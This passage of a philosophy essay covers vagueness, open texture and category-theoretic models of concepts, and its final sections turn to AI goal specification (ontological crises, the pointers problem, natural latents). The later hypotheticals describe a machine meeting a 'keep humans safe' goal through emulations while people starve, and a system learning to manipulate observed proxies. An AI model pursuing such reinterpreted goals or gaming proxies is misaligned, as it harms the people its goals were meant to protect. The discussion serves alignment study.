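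The paper reports an average agreement between people of 50%, and as low as 33% for some words. If the questions had two possible answers, these can't be simple rates of agreement, because random pairs of people would agree at least about half the time however opinion was divided. The clusters may also be partly a product of the model. A method that looks for groups would probably find some even if opinions about finches varied smoothly.

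How we interpret the results also depends on what we mean by "concept". Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point to the same birds when asked for finches. On a causal theory of reference, they have one concept and different opinions. On a strict version of the relational view, they have two concepts, because the relations differ. Most people who talk about politicians would then be using different concepts. Block faced the same problem when he asked which beliefs about tigers belong to the meaning of "tiger". The experiment measures some of the differences between people, but it doesn't show which relations are part of a concept's meaning.

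### Is there a shared core?

There is strong evidence that people share the core of a concept and disagree only about its edges, if the core is a set of clear examples. Nobody in these studies seriously disputed that a chair is furniture, and Marti and colleagues note that Labov also found more disagreement about unusual containers than about typical ones.

People also share many beliefs about features. In the adjective experiment, almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided on whether seals are graceful. Some may have disagreed about the word "graceful" more than about seals. Rosch and Mervis tested chairs more directly by asking students to list the features of 15 pictured chairs. They found many more features common to all the chairs than to all the items of furniture, and they found a similar pattern for cars, tables and other categories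 at this level. Because they chose only pictures that people would clearly call chairs, the result doesn't show how much borderline cases such as beanbags have in common with clear examples.

There is less evidence that the core is a hidden rule that settles difficult cases. Hampton describes an experiment in which people considered the offspring of two zebras whose special diet had made it look and behave exactly like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra, and only a third said that a fruit from an orange tree was an orange if it looked and tasted like a lemon. Some may have believed that the diet changed the animal's inner nature, but most didn't treat parentage as decisive. Barbara Malt found that people don't classify liquids as water by their chemistry alone, which weakens the intuition behind Putnam's Twin Earth.

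Lance Rips's results point the other way. He told participants about a birdlike creature that came to look like an insect after exposure to chemicals. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton objects that the same people answered both questions and that they could not say the creature had changed kind. Both sets of results matter for the concept "human", because people may have to decide whether ancestry counts for more than appearance and behaviour.

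Even disagreement at the edges can come from more than different degrees of strictness. Suppose three people classify three seats:

| Is it a chair? | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree stump with a carved back | no | yes | no |
| Beanbag | no | no | yes |

Ann and Bob could be using the same ranking of seats, from most to least chairlike, with Ann setting a higher cutoff for what counts as a chair. Bob and Cara must be using different rankings, because he puts the stump above the beanbag and she puts it below. He may care about backs and she about comfort.

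Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, found two kinds of disagreement in how 250 Belgian students judged what belongs to eight categories, including furniture and sports. In their model, each group of people has its own ranking of the items, and each person has a cut-off. The further an item ranks above a person's cut-off, the more likely that person is to say it belongs. Some people drew the line at different places on a shared ranking, while others belonged to groups whose rankings emphasised different features. For example, people who think sport is about exertion will accept hiking more readily than darts, and people who think it is about rules and competition will do the reverse.

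A single scale of "chairness" with adjustable cut-offs could therefore represent the difference between Ann and Bob, but it would misrepresent the difference between Bob and Cara. Most dining chairs have backs and are comfortable, so Bob and Cara could shop for them together without noticing that they use the word "chair" differently.

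## Vagueness and open texture in a formalism of objects and morphisms

Ann, Bob and Cara disagreed about which seats are chairs, but one person can also be unsure whether a particular seat is a chair. The seat may be a borderline case, or it may be a kind of thing that nobody had in mind when they learned the word "chair". A category can represent the first kind of doubt fairly well if its links come in degrees. The second kind is harder to represent because the category may not contain the new thing.

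### Borderline cases, families and missing rules

According to *Vagueness and Family Resemblance* (Ben-Yami, 2015), a concept is vague if our usage gives reasons both for and against applying it to some things, and neither set of reasons is sufficient. Colour words are vague because the samples we use to explain "red" and "orange" leave some shades in between.

Family resemblance is different from vagueness. Wittgenstein's example was "game". Solitaire has no competitors, and war has winners and losers but isn't a game. Ben-Yami points out that "red" is vague without being a family-resemblance word, since we can explain it with a single sample. A family-resemblance concept can also be precise. The natural, real and complex numbers resemble each other in overlapping ways, and if mathematicians decided to call nothing else a number, the concept would have a sharp boundary.

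The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described open texture in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) write in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be an object such that neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined seeing and stroking a cat that later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and asked whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He also imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

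Wittgenstein gave a similar example in which someone goes to fetch a chair and it disappears. A moment later it is back and she can touch it, and then it disappears again. We have no rule for whether to call this a chair, and we have never needed one.

Waismann thought that "vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot". We can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres tall, to use Shapiro and Roberts's example, but we can't write a rule for a situation that we haven't thought of. Waismann also described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, a description that *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) rejects. Tennis illustrates the difference. It has no rule about how high a player may throw the ball, so there are no borderline heights between those clearly allowed and those clearly forbidden.

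### From a chair to a stool in ten steps

The sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. In the paradox, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains don't make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, such an argument needs a word that is true of the first member of a series and false of the last. The series must also move in very small steps and be ordered by something relevant to whether the word applies.

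A carpenter could build the series for "chair". Seat 0 is a dining chair with a back 50 centimetres high. Each of the next ten seats has a back 5 centimetres lower than the one before, so seat 10 has no back and is a stool. Any two neighbouring seats look similar enough to count as the same kind of seat.

Suppose we make a category with the seats as objects and an arrow in each direction between neighbours, where an arrow means "close enough to count as the same kind". Arrows in a category must compose, so the arrows from seat 0 to seat 1 and from seat 1 to seat 2 give an arrow from seat 0 to seat 2. After nine compositions there is an arrow from the dining chair to the stool, and likewise one back. If we allow at most one arrow from any seat to another, as we do when arrows represent a relation, then all eleven seats are isomorphic. By the Yoneda lemma, their arrows to and from other objects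 can't distinguish them. This is correct for the category we made, but only because we required closeness to be transitive, and in reality it isn't.

Family resemblance raises the same problem as the row of colour cards from red to green, because two games can each share features with a third and have little in common with each other. If resemblance composed, a chain of resemblances from chess to war would also make chess resemble war.

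We can keep all the small steps if we change what an arrow means. When Wentworth treated a trip as a list of flights, flying out and back was different from staying at home. Similarly, an arrow could be a list of steps between neighbouring seats. The composite arrow from seat 0 to seat 10 would then mean that ten small changes lead from the chair to the stool, which is true and harmless. Composition still works, but the arrows no longer mean "same kind".

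### Links with degrees

Most people who want to keep the original meaning let the links have degrees. Let s(A,B) be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how alike seats A and B are. This gives an enriched category if

s(A,A) = 1 and s(A,B) ⊗ s(B,C) ≤ s(A,C),

where ⊗ is some rule for combining two degrees. Bradley and colleagues used multiplication for their probabilities, but other rules also satisfy the axioms. Suppose each seat is alike to degree 0.9 with the next:

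| Rule | How it combines a and b | Ten links of 0.9 force the ends to be alike to at least |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of a and b | 0.9 |
| Multiplication | ab | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 |

The paradox returns under the minimum rule. If A and B are alike to degree at least 0.9, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too, so "alike to degree at least 0.9" is transitive, just as "same kind" was. Smaller steps make the problem worse. If the carpenter builds a hundred steps of half a centimetre and adjacent objects are alike to degree 0.99, the first and last must be alike to degree at least 0.99.

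The other rules are much less sensitive to how finely she divides the series. A hundred links of 0.99 give 0.37 by multiplication and 0 by the Łukasiewicz rule. If we define the difference between two seats as 1 − s(A,B), the Łukasiewicz rule becomes the composition condition for colour ratings, except that no difference can exceed 1.

The figures in the table's last column are only lower limits on how alike the two ends are, but they can still conflict with people's ratings. If people rate the dining chair and the stool as alike to degree 0.2, the multiplication rule requires at least one of the ten neighbouring pairs to have a rating of 0.85 or less. If they rate every neighbouring pair 0.9, their ratings don't form an enriched category under this rule.

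We also need a number for how much of a chair each seat is. Call it C(A), and require that

C(A) ⊗ s(A,B) ≤ C(B),

so that something very like a chair is itself nearly a chair. This is the enriched version of a functor's action on arrows. Under the Łukasiewicz rule we can let C fall by 0.1 at each step, from 1 for the dining chair to 0 for the stool. Multiplication doesn't allow this with links of 0.9, because the stool would then be a chair to degree 0.35 or more.

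### Goguen's degrees of truth

The American computer scientist Joseph Goguen worked on both problems in the late 1960s. Lotfi Zadeh had introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. A fuzzy set assigns each thing a degree of membership from 0 to 1, instead of simply containing it or not. In 1969 Goguen proposed a logic in which sentences have degrees of truth.

The sorites argument for our seats uses ten premises of the form "if seat n is a chair, then seat n + 1 is a chair". Let a be the degree to which seat n is a chair and b the lower degree for seat n + 1. The Łukasiewicz rule gives the premise the degree 1 − a + b, which is 0.9 for every premise if the degree falls by 0.1 from each seat to the next. The argument is tempting because every premise is nearly true, but each step lowers the conclusion's degree of truth by 0.1, so after ten steps the conclusion is completely false.

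In the logic based on multiplication, the premise has degree b/a. This is 0.9 for the first step, but it falls to 0.5 when C drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and to 0 when C drops from 0.1 to 0. The last premise is therefore wholly false, which creates a sharp boundary one small step before the stool. We can avoid this by never letting C reach 0, but then we have to say that a bare stool is slightly a chair.

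Logicians who use degrees of truth still disagree about what is wrong with the sorites argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a valid argument only has to preserve complete truth, the sorites is valid but some of its premises aren't completely true. Kenton Machina proposed instead that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard the sorites is invalid, because its premises are all true to degree 0.9 or more and its conclusion is true to degree 0.

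A single scale also forces us to rank things that may not be comparable. Two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness without either being redder than the other. Bob ranked a stump with a carved back above a beanbag, and Cara did the opposite. In 1967, Goguen generalised fuzzy sets by allowing degrees to come from other ordered collections. A degree could be, for example, a pair of numbers, one for the back and one for comfort. One pair would be higher than another only if neither of its numbers was lower and at least one was higher. If the stump had (0.7, 0.2) and the beanbag (0, 0.9), neither would be more of a chair than the other.

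### Tull's fuzzy concepts

Goguen's degrees can be assigned in any pattern, so a seat with a 10-centimetre back and one with a 30-centimetre back could both count as chairs while one with a 20-centimetre back does not. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that concepts are regions in a space of qualities such as colour, taste or size, and that anything between two members of a concept is also a member. In *A Categorical Semantics of Fuzzy Concepts in Conceptual Spaces*, Tull (2021) looks for a version of this condition that works with degrees.

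The obvious version of convexity for graded concepts requires a point between two others to belong to the concept at least as much as whichever of the two belongs less. Tull shows that this condition can fail when we combine concepts by multiplying their degrees of membership. Let C(x) = 1 − x/2 and D(y) = (y² + 1)/2, for x and y between 0 and 1. Each satisfies the condition, since C only falls and D only rises. Their product is 0.5 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but about 0.469 at the point halfway between them.

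He therefore requires concepts to be log-concave, which means that

C(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ C(x)^p · C(y)^(1−p)

for every p between 0 and 1. He proves that this is the most generous condition that guarantees the betweenness property, survives multiplication and allows a few simple concepts, such as those whose degree changes along a straight line. One way to build such a concept is to choose some examples, fill in the region between them, and let the degree fall away from that region in a bell curve.

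In Tull's category, the objects are these spaces. A morphism from one space to another takes each point to a probability distribution over the other space, with a log-concavity condition. The fuzzy concepts on a space are exactly the morphisms from it to a space with a single point. A blurred observation of a seat is a morphism from the single point into the space. Composing the observation with the concept "chair" gives a number, the average degree to which the seat might be a chair. So a formalism of objects and morphisms can include vague concepts without causing problems for composition, because the morphisms represent concepts and observations, not sameness of kind.

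The betweenness condition may be too strict for a family-resemblance word such as "chair". Something halfway between a dining chair and a beanbag might be a stiff sack on short legs, which few people would call a chair. Bechberger and Kühnberger's *Formal Ways for Measuring Relations between Concepts in Conceptual Spaces* (2018) instead uses star-shaped regions, in which everything between a member and the centre is a member, but a point between two outlying members need not be.

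### Many precise models

Supervaluationists keep ordinary logic but give up the idea that there is one correct model. They consider every reasonable way of making a vague word precise, and count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. Bas van Fraassen developed the method in 1966, and Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in 1975.

For our series, suppose the last chair could reasonably be any of seats 3 to 7, and every seat after it is a stool. This gives five precise models:

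| Last chair | Is seat 5 a chair? | Is seat 5 a stool? | Are seats 5 and 6 of the same kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Seat 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Seat 5 | yes | no | no |
| Seat 6 | yes | no | yes |
| Seat 7 | yes | no | yes |

Each model divides the series into chairs and stools at one place, so "same kind" composes within the model. Composition never takes us from a chair to a stool, because the two neighbours on either side of the division have no link between them. The place of the division depends on the model. Following Lawvere, we can represent the five models as functors from a single theory to Set, where the sets of seats assigned to Chair and Stool differ from one functor to another.

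Fine pointed out that borderline sentences can be connected. Seat 5 is a borderline case of both "chair" and "stool", but it is certainly not both a chair and a stool. If seat 6 is a chair, then so is seat 5, which has a higher back. Fine called these penumbral connections. They hold in all five models, and we can write them into the theory as conditions that every functor has to meet.

Degrees of truth have difficulty with these connections. Suppose seat 5 is a chair to degree 0.5 and a stool to degree 0.5. "Seat 5 is a chair and a stool" should have degree 0. If there is an exact copy of seat 5, "Seat 5 and its copy are both chairs" should have degree 0.5, because either both are chairs or neither is. Each sentence joins two parts of degree 0.5, so no rule that uses only the degrees of the parts can give both answers. The minimum rule gives 0.5 for both sentences, and the Łukasiewicz rule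 gives 0 for both. If we instead count models in the table, seat 5 is a chair in three of the five, it is both a chair and a stool in none, and it and its copy are both chairs in three.

The method also has odd consequences. "Some seat is the last chair in the series" is true in every model and therefore true, but "this is the last chair" is not true of any seat. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require a particular seat to be the last chair in every model. The reply is consistent, but to accept it we must accept that there can be a last chair without any particular seat being the last chair.

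### The degrees are precise too

Every method requires us to supply exact numbers. A fuzzy concept assigns seat 4 a degree such as 0.6, although nobody could justify choosing 0.6 over 0.61. It also separates the seats that are fully chairs from those that fall slightly short. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) notes that the prototypical instances of a fuzzy concept always form a crisp concept, one with a sharp boundary. The table of precise models has the same problem, because it allows the last chair to be seat 3 but not seat 2. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, meaning that it is unclear where the unclear cases begin.

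Michael Tye tries to avoid these lines by describing the theory itself in vague language. Mark Sainsbury thinks that vague words have no boundaries, and compares falling under one to being attracted by a magnetic pole. Dominic Hyde uses infinitely many values as a formal device, without claiming that truth has degrees. Hyde's attitude is probably best for someone who only wants a working formalism. An engineer can use 0.6 in a calculation if the result would be much the same with 0.55 or 0.65. The exactness causes trouble when someone sets a cut-off at 0.6 and treats the seats on either side differently.

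Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson think that "chair" has a sharp boundary, fixed in a very complicated way by how people use the word, and that we can't find out where it is. If they are right, an ordinary category of chairs and stools is enough to represent the facts, but nobody could know whether they had drawn it correctly.

Contextualists think the boundary between "chair" and "stool" moves with context. Diana Raffman observed that when we consider two neighbouring seats together, we always put them in the same category, but when we classify seats one at a time, we eventually switch from "chair" to "stool". At that moment the context changes, and we would now call the previous seat a stool too. If this is right, the arrow from seat 4 to seat 5 and the arrow from seat 5 to seat 6 may belong to different contexts, in which case we were not justified in composing them. This is an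 attractive explanation of why each step seems correct. Critics object that the sorites is about the seats themselves, not what speakers do as they move along the series.

### A case outside the space

Fuzzy concepts and precise models both require someone to list the possible cases first. Tull's fuzzy concept is a function from a fixed space to the numbers from 0 to 1, so it assigns a value only to points in that space. If the space records only the height and width of a seat, no point in it can represent Wittgenstein's disappearing chair.

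We could add a dimension y for the fraction of the time a seat is missing, where y = 0 for every chair anyone has ever owned. The new concept must agree with the old one when y = 0. Many functions do, including the old degree C(x), which ignores y, and C(x)·(1 − y), which makes a seat less of a chair the more of the time it is missing. Both are log-concave, so both meet Tull's conditions. For a perfect dining chair that is missing 90% of the time, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.1. Our previous use of "chair" doesn't determine which to choose.

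Sometimes a new case contradicts a condition built into the category. Simon Blackburn's example is "mother". People used to assume that the woman who produces the egg also carries the child. The author of an olog could therefore draw two arrows from "a child" to "a woman", one for each role, and declare them equal. Once doctors could transfer an embryo from one woman to another, some children had a different woman in each role. No functor to Set can include these children and satisfy that equation, so the author has to change the olog and not just add rows to its tables.

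Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways speakers deal with such cases. Speakers may decide whether the word applies, use it in different senses for different purposes, or invent new terms, such as "gestational mother". Each leads to a different category. Deciding that the word applies adds an arrow from the new case to the old concept, using different senses requires several categories or functors, and inventing new terms adds objects.

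Many philosophers think that words for natural kinds are exempt from open texture, because scientists can discover what gold really is and so settle cases that nobody foresaw. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on this view, but they note that Waismann used gold as one of his main examples and that even chemists and physicists only need their terms to work in worlds with laws like ours. They find it intuitive that words for artefacts, including "chair", have open texture.

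### Rules for extending a concept

Category theorists have a standard method for extending a functor to new objects. Let C be a category of familiar cases, D a larger category that also contains the new ones, and J the functor that places C inside D. Let F be a functor that takes each familiar case to a verdict. We want a functor G from D to the verdicts such that G∘J = F.

The left Kan extension is a functor L on D, together with a natural transformation from F to L∘J, such that every natural transformation from F to G∘J, for any G, comes from exactly one natural transformation from L to G. The right Kan extension, R, reverses the direction of these transformations.

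The definition becomes much simpler for degrees. Put an arrow from seat A to seat B if B is at least as good a candidate for being a chair as A is in every respect that matters. Let the verdicts be numbers from 0 to 1, with an arrow from a lower number to a higher one. Then

L(new seat) = the highest verdict on any familiar seat with an arrow to the new one,

R(new seat) = the lowest verdict on any familiar seat with an arrow from the new one.

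Suppose we call a low-backed seat a chair to degree 0.4 and a plain dining chair a chair to degree 0.9, and a designer builds something that is a better example of a chair than the first and a worse one than the second. L gives 0.4 and R gives 0.9. Every other extension that respects the arrows gives a value in between, and no theorem selects one of them.

Suppose she builds a seat that holds people up on a jet of air, and nobody can say whether it is a better or worse candidate than any familiar seat. It therefore has no arrows to or from the familiar seats. By the usual convention for an empty list, L is 0 and R is 1, so the two rules give opposite answers, and we can infer nothing about the new seat from the familiar ones.

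Similarity works in much the same way. Bechberger and Kühnberger set a thing's degree of membership in a concept to its greatest similarity to any point in the concept's core. If all core members have degree 1, this is the lowest degree allowed by the condition C(A) ⊗ s(A,B) ≤ C(B), so it is a left Kan extension of the core. Clear non-chairs can set an upper limit. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, a seat whose similarity to a clear chair is 0.6 must be a chair to degree at least 0.6, and if its similarity to a clear stool is 0.3, it can be a chair to degree at most 0.7. This range is narrow and useful, but finding it requires measuring both similarities first. Nobody knows how to measure them for the jet of air until they have decided which of its features matter.

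### Judges and precedents

If every verdict is yes or no, the Kan extensions resemble two attitudes a judge might take to precedent. A judge following the left extension calls a new seat a chair only if it is at least as good a candidate as something an earlier judge accepted, and so excludes the jet of air. A judge following the right extension calls a new seat a chair unless an earlier judge rejected an equally good or better candidate, and so includes the jet of air.

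Robert Brandom has used judges as a model for how all concepts get their content. Topos Institute's *Responsible mathematics and metaphors of semantics* (2023) explains his account through common law, in which judges rely on earlier decisions rather than a written statute. A judge chooses which earlier decisions count as precedents and presents them as gradually revealing a principle. Later judges will do the same to her decision. The essay adds that category theorists treat mathematical words this way. They define "product" by a general property, reinterpret the multiplication of numbers as an example of it, and set aside any past uses that don't fit.

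Precedents can also conflict, and the Kan extensions don't cover that case. Suppose one judge has accepted a low-backed seat as a chair, and another has rejected a seat that differs only in having a higher back. These verdicts don't respect the arrow between the two seats, so F isn't a functor and there is nothing to extend. A third judge, faced with a back of medium height, first has to decide which verdict was a mistake, and the rule for extending F doesn't help her do that. If she discards the rejection, she must call the new seat a chair, and if she discards the acceptance, she must refuse to.

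Brandom's judges have to give reasons and, according to the essay, must not choose their precedents arbitrarily, but only other judges check those reasons. That may be all we can expect for a word like "chair". This account explains how a community reaches a verdict on a new case, but leaves open whether a different community with the same history could reasonably have reached another one.

### Whether Yoneda claimed to be complete

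A category theorist could reply that this objection does not count against the Yoneda lemma. Adding an object gives a different category, in which the lemma still holds and every hom-functor has another entry. On this view, the lemma does not imply that the old hom-functor would contain the new entry.

The reply is correct about the lemma, but the furniture category shows that it creates a problem for the relational view. Suppose we add an object for the jet of air. It could have arrows to Chair, Seat and Furniture, only to Seat and Furniture, only to Furniture, or to none of them. Each option gives a category that contains the original four concepts with their morphisms unchanged. The new entry in Chair's hom-functor is 1 in the first category and 0 in the others, and someone who knew the old hom-functor perfectly could not tell which value is right. If the meaning of "chair" includes how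 to apply the word to new things, then the old morphisms were not the whole meaning.

The defender could instead start with a category that contains every possible seat, including the ones nobody has thought of, so there would be no new objects to add. But if Waismann is right, our use of the word "chair" doesn't always determine whether a possible seat has an arrow to Chair, so somebody would have to decide the remaining cases.

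Mathematicians rarely face this problem, because their definitions of morphisms already cover objects they haven't discovered yet. A morphism between groups is a function that preserves multiplication, and this definition settles which morphisms a newly discovered group has to every other group. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, reports that Waismann thought mathematical concepts had no open texture for a similar reason. The definition of "natural number", for example, generates the whole series. But Ben-Yami, following Wittgenstein, argues that earlier use of the broader word "number" didn't settle whether it should include the complex numbers or Georg Cantor's infinite ones. Mathematicians had to decide, as furniture makers and their customers would have to decide about the jet of air.

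## Stating values over chairs and humans

Furniture makers can take years to decide whether a jet of air is a chair, but a machine instructed to keep humans safe has to act before such questions are settled. It may encounter things that nobody considered when writing the instructions. Its model of the world may also change, so that the goal refers to a concept the new model doesn't contain.

### One goal and two translations

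Suppose the machine's first world model is a small olog:

```
             has maker
a promise  ------------->  a human  -- has condition -->  a condition
           ------------->
            has recipient
```

A condition is either "safe" or "harmed", and the goal is that every human's condition is "safe". The machine then learns a better model, which also contains emulations. An emulation is a program that reproduces a person's brain so accurately that it says and decides what she would. Nobody can build one yet, but they make a useful test. Two functors carry the old model into the new one:

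| Old model | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| a human | a living person | an emulation |
| a promise | a promise between living people | a promise between emulations |
| safe | alive and well | running without errors |
| harmed | injured or dead | corrupted or deleted |

If a machine's goal is stated only through morphisms, it can be read as being about humans or about computers, because both readings preserve every morphism. Under the second reading, the machine could let everyone starve and still meet its goal perfectly, as long as the computers kept running.

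Adding more relations to the old model, such as that humans have a pulse and need oxygen, would require a more accurate emulation but wouldn't exclude one. Engineers could give the emulation a simulated body with a simulated pulse that stops when the simulated oxygen runs out.

Facts outside the pattern can rule out the second translation. If "oxygen" already refers to the gas in the room, we can test the translations by removing that gas, because only the living person will collapse. The first translation also fits the history better, since the machine formed its concept from observations caused by living people, before any emulations existed. The purpose of the instruction matters too. The people who wrote it presumably wanted themselves and their children not to die, but some of them might think that they would survive as emulations and want the rule to cover those as well.

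In other cases these facts may not give an answer. Suppose a woman dies just after doctors scan her brain, and her emulation goes on keeping her promises to her daughter. Did the machine fail to keep a human safe? Would deleting the emulation kill one? People have sometimes lost the ability to keep promises while their bodies lived on, but nobody has kept that ability after their body died, so speakers have never had to decide whether "human" covers such a case. The word has open texture here, and a mistake about whether it applies could be fatal.

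We don't need emulations to find disputed cases:

| Case | Living human body | Human parents | Can make promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | yes | yes | yes |
| Newborn baby | yes | yes | no |
| Embryo a few days old | disputed | yes | no |
| Patient on a ventilator whose brain has died | disputed | yes | no |
| Emulation of a living woman | no | disputed | yes |

Almost everyone counts a baby as human, so being human can't require the ability to make promises. Many legal systems treat a brain-dead patient on a ventilator as dead, while some families and religious communities do not. More medical facts would not settle every such dispute, because people can agree about what is happening in the patient's body and still disagree about whether the patient is a living human.

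### De Blanc's corridor

A machine might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt to deal with such crises.

De Blanc's models have finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state changes probabilistically, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A utility function U gives a value to each state of the old model. He looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average of U over that distribution, so the translated goal is U∘φ.

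To choose φ, he also looks for a map ψ in the other direction. Let T₀ and T₁ describe what a given action does in the old and new models. He wants

ψ∘T₀∘φ ≈ T₁ and φ∘T₁∘ψ ≈ T₀

for every action, and he wants the two models to predict similar sensor readings. This is an approximate, two-way version of the square in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*. He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total.

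In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's program found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this map:

| New position | Matching old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
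| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other position 0, which is what most people would expect.

For some goals, the method matches the intended meaning only by chance. If the agent had wanted to stand at the third position of the four, the same map would give new position 4 a value of 1 and position 3 about a half. That suits someone who meant "next to the right end", but someone who meant "third from the left" would want position 3. Both descriptions picked out the same place in the old corridor, so we can't tell from the old model which one was meant.

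The method also depends on how actions and sensor readings are labeled. If we swapped "left" and "right" in the new model's labels, the best map would reverse the corridor and send the agent to the wrong end. De Blanc avoids this by assuming that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves open what to do when they change. He calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

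Shared sensors alone may not protect Ann from being replaced by her emulation. Suppose the old model has two states, "Ann is safe" and "Ann is dead", and the machine can observe her only through text messages. The old model predicts messages if she is safe and silence if she is dead. In the new model, her emulation can answer after her death. The translation that best fits the sensor readings then takes "Ann is dead and her emulation is answering" to "Ann is safe".

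Adding a pulse monitor helps less than we might hope, because messages without a pulse fit neither "Ann is safe" nor "Ann is dead" well. Suppose that, according to the old model, the monitor misses the pulse of one safe person in a hundred, and messages arrive from one dead person in ten thousand. Going by the readings alone, "Ann is safe" is still the better match. If we swapped the two figures, "Ann is dead" would match better. Whether Ann's death counts as harm would therefore depend on an old estimate of how often monitors fail.

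### Caring about what we can't observe

We could avoid translating goals by defining them over sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because an agent's builders care about the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values depend mostly on latent variables, the quantities in their models of the world that they infer but don't observe. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables, because our eyes receive only light. We want other people to *be* happy, not just to look happy to us. We may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living a good life, even though we will never find out.

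This makes values hard to learn from what people say and do. Wentworth imagines ranking possible worlds based on pictures an AI system shows him. One world contains a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, he won't rank that world any lower. If he sees mass graves, perhaps in a picture of a news broadcast, the system may learn only that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

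The system can use the actual values of a person's latent variables, rather than his estimates of them, only if those variables correspond to something in the world. They belong to his model, which may be wrong. Wentworth asks what a system should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. If it adopts her model, it will make bad predictions, but a better model may contain no ghosts to make happy. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in somebody's model, and what "correspond" means.

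*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a stricter view of latent variables from the statistician Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that they will "never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". On this view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for correlations between test scores. This is a useful warning to psychologists who invent a name and then assume that it refers to something, but the view is much less plausible for the missing friend, who is alive or dead regardless of what anyone observes.

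### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth's answer for at least some concepts is his natural abstraction hypothesis. He applied it even to alien minds with similar data in an abstract for Topos Institute's 2021 meeting. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the mathematical version.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent Λ can have two useful properties:

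- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent with both properties is natural. For example, the temperature of a gas is approximately natural over two well-separated portions of the gas. We can measure the temperature in either portion, and once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion reveals almost nothing about the other.

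The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts and that each has a latent that mediates between those parts. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The exact version has a short proof. Let Λ be Alice's natural latent, which equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), and let M be Bob's latent. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Λ is therefore independent of itself given M, which is possible only if it has a single possible value once M is known. This makes Λ a function of M. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might use. Bob can use X₁ or X₂, since either one mediates trivially, so Alice's latent must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent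 is a function of the other.

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that the conclusion still holds approximately. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. We flip it a thousand times, note whether heads or tails came up more often, and then do the same again. The two majorities usually match. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias would leave us, on average, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

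### Is a chair a natural latent?

The features of an individual chair work quite well as a latent. Let X₁ be a detailed photograph of the chair on Monday and X₂ one on Tuesday. Either photograph alone shows the chair's shape, colour and the crack in its leg. Once we know these, Monday's photograph tells us little more about Tuesday's, provided the light and the clutter in the room change independently. If a cushion stayed on the chair both days, the latent has to include the cushion.

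The kind "chair" is more difficult. We could let X₁ and X₂ be two large batches of chairs, like the two batches of coin flips. The latent would be a set of statistics, such as how often chairs have arms and how high their seats are. But somebody has to recognise chairs to assemble the batches.

We could instead use two large batches of everything people sit on. Both would have roughly the same statistics, which might show a dense cluster of things with backs and a thinner spread of things with low backs or none. Alice and Bob could agree on all of this and still draw the line between chairs and stools in different places.

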